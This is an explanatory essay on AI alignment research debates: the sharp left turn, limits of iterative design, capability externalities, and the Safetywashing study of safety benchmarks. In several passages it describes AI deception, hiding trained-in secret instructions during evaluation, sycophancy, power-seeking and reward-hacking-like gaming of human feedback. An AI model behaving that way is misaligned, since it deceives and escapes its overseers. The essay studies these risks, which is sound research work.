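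In July 2022, Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* and concluded that most of them assumed the turn would not happen or tried to avoid it. He invented most of the dialogue for his opponents and apologised for any misrepresentation. One exchange was real, and it concerned a small benchmark much like those that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues had collected pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression and the word always matched, so a model had no way to determine which one the label described. Some unlabelled pictures showed a conflict, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. A good method would detect that the label had two possible meanings and retain both.

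Armstrong said that after many years he no longer expected the key insights to come from philosophy or mathematics, and that practical experiments now seemed necessary. Soares was happy for people to try such methods, but did not see how they would help anyone aim an AI after the turn. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, compared the safety of image classifiers and the alignment of far more general AI to building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Soares had a higher opinion of a few theoretical projects that MIRI supported, but estimated that at the past decade's pace they would need a century to produce enough understanding. That estimate largely concedes Hendrycks and Woodside's point about tractability.

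Others doubted that the turn would happen. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that the plans he favoured did not deal with it, but said this was because he thought it unlikely. He had struggled to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky expected it. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave their view a probability of perhaps 20%. Another commenter rejected the comparison with evolution, arguing that natural selection shaped how people learn and what their brains find rewarding but did not train their goals directly. On this view, the way a child acquires values is a better guide to AI training than the evolution of the species. Experiments on how well alignment training carries over to new situations are relevant to this disagreement, but they cannot show what would happen in much more capable systems.

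### Hidden problems and vague ones

John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, argued against relying on trial and error even if AI's abilities do not jump suddenly. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argued that humanity will probably survive if people can see what goes wrong with AI and fix it, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on situations where people can't.

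Attempts to fix a problem sometimes hide it. Wentworth imagined a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, and customers are no better off. He thought training on human feedback had the same flaw, because it rewards a model for any mistake that the judges overlook.

In other cases, nobody knows what to look for. Someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly and publish the plans without asking whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, but the harm took decades to become clear, so laboratory tests of the fuel would have missed it.

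The examples are persuasive, but Wentworth's conclusion about priorities is less so. Even if trial and error could make AI safe, someone would still have to do the work, and a company in a hurry might not. One reader also objected that trial and error works to varying degrees. Researchers can often restate a difficult problem to get better feedback, as Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to do with microcosms.

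In an exchange under Soares's July post, Christiano and Wentworth disagreed about how far researchers can rely on such restatements. Christiano advised people to identify the hardest difficulties they could describe concretely, try to solve those, and expect to meet others later. He thought Soares's account of the sharp left turn was too vague to be useful. Christiano and his colleagues wrote down specific ways an AI might gain abilities outside its training, such as searching for plans internally or reasoning about how to think better, and asked whether a given safety method would still work. Some of these cases posed real problems, but Christiano saw none that fundamentally changed the task.

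Wentworth replied that Christiano's approach assumed that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem was not the hard part, and that it would automatically fail if this assumption was wrong. Wentworth preferred to look for a pattern in the failures of many different plans and then try to state it precisely. He also thought that working from one concrete failure at a time would lead researchers to ignore dangers they did not yet know about.

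Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant examples of a difficulty and an explanation of how it would defeat a particular plan, which did not have to be formal. He said existing plans already failed for reasons people could describe, such as an AI deceiving its trainers. He knew of none that overcame all those problems and failed only because of a sharp left turn. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real problem is that security is hard.

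Christiano's standard is sensible for choosing research, because researchers cannot work on a danger that nobody can describe, but it does not show that the danger is absent. The exchange was also not simply between theory and experiment. Christiano's own work was largely theoretical, but like Hendrycks and Woodside, he wanted specific problems that others could check.

### Later positions

By 2025, MIRI no longer expected theory to be ready in time. In *The Problem*, its researchers accept that a theory of intelligence could in principle connect an AI's behaviour in training with what it would do if it could seize power. But they say nobody is close to one, and that its first real test would come when failure meant extinction. They think the work could easily take several generations of researchers, so they call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence. MIRI's research leadership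 puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

MIRI's researchers also cite experimental evidence, including work from 2024 in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training and the model kept them hidden during evaluations. This resembles the trojan research that Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended. MIRI's researchers regard such results as early signs of danger, and worry that observers will dismiss them because today's models are still bad at deception. Since Hendrycks called for a pause of his own in 2026, he and MIRI have been closer on policy than on research.

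Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, was less sure than Wentworth that trial and error must fail. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Harms imagined a very careful team with an AI roughly equal to a thousand brilliant people thinking at high speed. The AI mostly accepts correction, and the team tries to make it do so with full reliability. Harms guessed that the attempt had a 25% chance of being ruined by a jump in ability, a 50% chance of being ruined by deception, and a 70% chance of failing because the team was confused about what it wanted. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms thought trying this with a superintelligence would be reckless, but did not think anyone could know in advance that it would fail.

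Wentworth replied that training could reward the AI only for appearing to search its own thoughts for bad intentions, not for actually searching them. He thought people who measure a convenient substitute for what they care about usually misunderstand what they have measured, and would often do better to ignore the measurement. Harms asked whether other fields had made progress despite similar problems. Wentworth said most had not, except where something helped, such as feedback from a market in which enough customers could recognise a fault.

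Researchers who study trained models had a similar argument in late 2025, after Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It would instead work on problems more directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Hendrycks commented that the failure of the earlier approach had been entirely foreseeable.

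Ngo instead complained in his own comment that large parts of AI safety were no longer even trying to do work that could solve alignment. He wanted more "science-type" research, which might explain something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He considered almost no areas reliably good except agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering, broadly defined to include much academic science. He thought methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be certain beforehand that they would. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% and agreed that engineering might reduce it, but he did not want to rely on the luck he thought this would require.

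## Measurements of whether safety research makes models safer

Shah believed engineering could make AI safer, but checking whether it does requires distinguishing a safer model from one that is merely more capable. In the fourth post of the sequence, Hendrycks and Woodside had proposed that researchers who say they have made AI safer should measure the improvement, measure their method's effect on general capabilities, and show that safety improved more than better capabilities alone would explain.

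### Moving the trend line

Hendrycks and Woodside illustrated the rule with a chart that plots image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their skill at anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike their training data. The chart measures that skill by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

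More accurate classifiers tended to be better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher could report progress on this safety problem just by building a more accurate classifier. But when Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trend line to 100% accuracy, it reached an AUROC of only about 88%. A detector at that level would still rate a normal example as more anomalous than a real anomaly about 12% of the time. The exact figure is a guess, because nobody had built such a classifier. Still, the trend is a reason to look for methods that improve anomaly detection at any given level of accuracy, instead of relying on gains in accuracy.

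In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing a new method on both a safety metric and ordinary measures of ability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. If only the safety metric improves, the method has probably made the model safer. If both improve, the overall effect is unclear, because greater capability brings its own dangers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a questionnaire, the x-risk sheet, for researchers to attach to their papers. It asks how the work might speed up general capabilities, and whether the skill being studied correlates with general intelligence in people. They filled in sheets for five papers, including one of their own on moral behaviour in text adventure games. In that sheet, they acknowledged that the team had made a small contribution to general capabilities by speeding up a popular software library to run its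 experiments.

### The rule applied to power-seeking

In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside asked whether general progress in AI would help with the problem each research area addresses, and whether work on that problem would advance AI in general. Power-averseness, which means getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need, is a good area for safety research by both criteria. General progress will probably make power-seeking worse, because a more capable model has more to gain from it, so the problem needs its own research. Research on power-averseness should lower general capabilities slightly, because it takes some options away from the model.

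Hendrycks and his colleagues were already working on penalties and limits for power. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagined models that estimate how much power a task requires before an agent starts it, and others that monitor whether agents gain more than they need. They did not separately analyze externalities for this area, but their x-risk sheet includes the question of whether an approach trades off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness. Companies may abandon an approach that does, unless regulations require it. Hendrycks and Woodside had raised the same problem when they asked what military would want a power-averse AI without an international agreement.

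They also recorded the objection that nobody can overcome an AI's incentive to gain power, so research on power-averseness will fail. Measuring externalities can show that this research is unlikely to speed up AI, but not that it will succeed against a system with strong reasons to seek power.

### How much externalities matter

Christiano accepted part of the rule in an online exchange with Hendrycks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build bigger models just to study their dangers sooner, since much of the apparent benefit comes from easy discoveries that somebody could make equally well later. He did not think the case was conclusive, but he found the opposing arguments from OpenAI and Anthropic unpersuasive.

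But Christiano thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that also improves capabilities, because researchers would give up realistic methods in return for small delays. He pointed out that any research that makes AI reliable in practice also makes products more valuable, and that models' confident false statements were a major obstacle to using them commercially. Hendrycks replied that he was not counting commercial value as a general capability, since a more honest model might sell better without reasoning or planning any better.

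Christiano suggested judging research by its safety progress minus X times how much it speeds up AI, where X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. He preferred ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities to one unit of safety with none. If a unit of capabilities brings a unit of acceleration, this preference follows from his formula as long as X is below 9. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

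Hendrycks agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but thought it a poor guide to everyday decisions because researchers face competition and large incentives to make models more capable. They will easily persuade themselves that the safety benefits justify the capability gains. He therefore wanted them to try to advance capabilities as little as possible, even if they sometimes fell short. His example was InstructGPT, an OpenAI alignment team's project to train a model on human preferences, which he thought had hastened ChatGPT and drawn billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed the excitement on OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to the public. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention.

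In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind InstructGPT. He argued that it was not yet very important to companies' profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also worried that safety researchers who avoided anything useful would lack the engineering experience to put later ideas into practice. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues instead that a small acceleration early in a period of exponential growth can bring a catastrophe much closer, and that these accelerations add up if every researcher reasons as Christiano did. Christiano complained that he had not seen a reasonable calculation supporting this concern, though his own figures were rough guesses.

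### Testing the safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to safety benchmarks. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks suggested the paper's idea. Safetywashing means presenting an advance in general capabilities as an advance in safety. If a safety benchmark mainly tracks capabilities, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model, then claim that its AI has become safer.

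To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues first needed a single measure of capability. They arranged the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense in a benchmark matrix, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that tests with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

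They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component, PC₁, and model i's capabilities score is its row of results multiplied by those weights:

Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the most capable models in the set, scored 4.85, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

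Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated each safety benchmark's capabilities correlation, the Spearman correlation between models' scores on the benchmark and their capabilities scores. A Spearman correlation is 100% if both scores rank the models in the same order, about 0% if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The team reversed some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 40% as low. The table shows some of the correlations.

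| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering difficult questions about long texts | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that an AI judge rates highly | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
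| Giving answers that people vote for | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

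Around half of the benchmarks had high correlations. Correlations with training compute, which the team could estimate for 21 of the chat models, were mostly similar. More training compute was therefore enough to improve many "safety" scores. QuALITY and GPQA were included because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Ren and colleagues concluded that both were really capabilities benchmarks.

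The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support Hendrycks and Woodside's complaint that people prefer smarter models. Ren and colleagues considered both benchmarks' correlations with the capabilities score high even for capabilities tests, whose correlations with each other averaged 67.5%. But a combined score is less noisy than a single test, so its correlations are usually higher. The capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variance in the tests that went into it, so a typical one of those tests should have a correlation of roughly √0.708, or 84%, with the score. MT-Bench comes close to that. Chatbot Arena is well below it, which suggests that people's votes also reflected something else, but that could be a pleasant style as easily as good conduct.

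The negative results matter more for deciding what to work on. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they did somewhat worse on MACHIAVELLI. The benchmark's separate measure of power-seeking had a correlation of −46.1% with capability. This fits the fifth post's prediction that general progress would make power-seeking worse, but the evidence is weak because MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models.

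### Calibration and the choice of metric

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it rains on 70% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. How strongly calibration correlates with accuracy can depend greatly on the metric. Ren and colleagues tried two common measures on language models. The root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1% with the models' accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, had a correlation of 95.5%.

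The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two terms. If a model is right a fraction p of the time when its confidence is c, these are:

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of calibration error and a second term called refinement, which shrinks as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that always gives 99% confidence and is right 95% of the time is overconfident, but its score is much better, at 0.0016 + 0.0475, or about 0.05.

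This strongly supports Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to separate calibration from accuracy. It also shows a limit of judging benchmarks by their correlations. The Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy changes little, and misleads mainly when comparing different models. Ren and colleagues acknowledged this but did not trust researchers to keep to that use once a benchmark became popular. For example, researchers studying blurred and corrupted images had once used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

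### Measurement against verbal argument

Ren and colleagues described alignment theory as a "highly discursive, top-down, and intuition-driven approach", which starts from large risks and reasons back to research problems. To show how unreliable this could be, they included lists, written by Hendrycks, of "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against most of the research areas.

The correlation between adversarial robustness and capabilities varied by benchmark. Scores on ANLI, an older set of deliberately difficult language questions, had a correlation of 81.5% with capabilities, and scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that confuse classifiers, had one of 97.9%. But resistance to jailbreaks was negatively correlated with capabilities, as was resistance to attacks that search for the small changes to an image most likely to fool a particular model. The measurements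 therefore did not support either of two plausible arguments in general. One is that robustness is separate from intelligence, just as tolerating poison doesn't make a person smarter. The other is that more capable AI will solve the problem, because a superintelligence would not fall for simple tricks.

Hendrycks's own past work, including ImageNet-A and ETHICS, did not always do well. In 2022 he and Woodside had recommended research on moral decision-making partly because its externalities were easy to avoid, yet ETHICS had one of the highest correlations. Some of their earlier arguments also appear on the lists of dubious arguments. One is the claim that people prefer smarter models, which the MT-Bench result supports. The lists are therefore better evidence that arguments need checking than that researchers should do without them.

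In the paper's conclusion, Ren and colleagues called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm for guiding ML safety research" and wanted empirical measurement to replace it. Hendrycks and Woodside had taken a milder position in 2022, offering to work alongside existing approaches. Elsewhere in the paper, Ren's team accepted that speculation can identify possible dangers. They objected mainly to long chains of verbal reasoning about how deep learning will behave.

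A theorist could accept every number in the paper and still reject this conclusion. One argument on the list for alignment is that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations when its goals do not, which is also the worry behind Soares's sharp left turn. Preference scores, which come from votes for the better of two chatbot answers, do not test this. Ren and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that if dangerous edge cases persist as models become more capable, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a good reason to stop calling preference scores a measure of alignment, but it is little evidence of whether the theorists' problem is real.

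### What a correlation leaves out

Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Purely random scores would also have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation of 20% or more, positive or negative, by chance, so some of the low results are hard to distinguish from zero. The high correlations are much more secure, although they come from models of very different sizes. Differences in training could matter more among a few leading models of similar ability. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the team recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

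A strongly negative correlation between a safety score and capability also has to be interpreted carefully. WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and reverses the scoring, so a model that knows hardly anything looks very safe. A company therefore can't pass off greater capability as greater safety, but it could improve its score by making a model worse at everything. Researchers still have to measure how a method affects useful abilities, as the 2022 rule requires.

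The paper also tests something slightly different from Hendrycks and Woodside's rule, which concerns whether a particular method advances capabilities. A correlation across existing models cannot show this. Someone could find a way to improve a model's TruthfulQA score without making it better at reasoning or planning, even though the score and these abilities usually improve together.

Ren and colleagues suggested that if a safety property rises with capabilities, larger models will probably improve it anyway, and safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. The 2022 chart is a reason for caution. Anomaly detection also improved with general ability, but the trend implied that the detector would still make many mistakes when the classifier was perfect. A correlation with capabilities doesn't show whether the safety score will rise far enough, or soon enough. The paper by Ren and colleagues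 also left out anomaly detection, trojans and transparency because they lacked well-established benchmarks, although Hendrycks and Woodside had recommended all three areas.

Hendrycks and Woodside distinguished honesty from truthfulness in 2022, and the TruthfulQA result showed that this popular benchmark mostly measured accuracy. In 2025, a team that included Center for AI Safety researchers released MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately. It compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure.

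This supports Hendrycks's view that researchers can turn a vague safety goal into something they can score. But MASK depends on the model revealing its beliefs when nobody is pushing it to lie. A model that told the same lie in both situations would look honest, and theorists at MIRI worry most about this kind of consistent deception.
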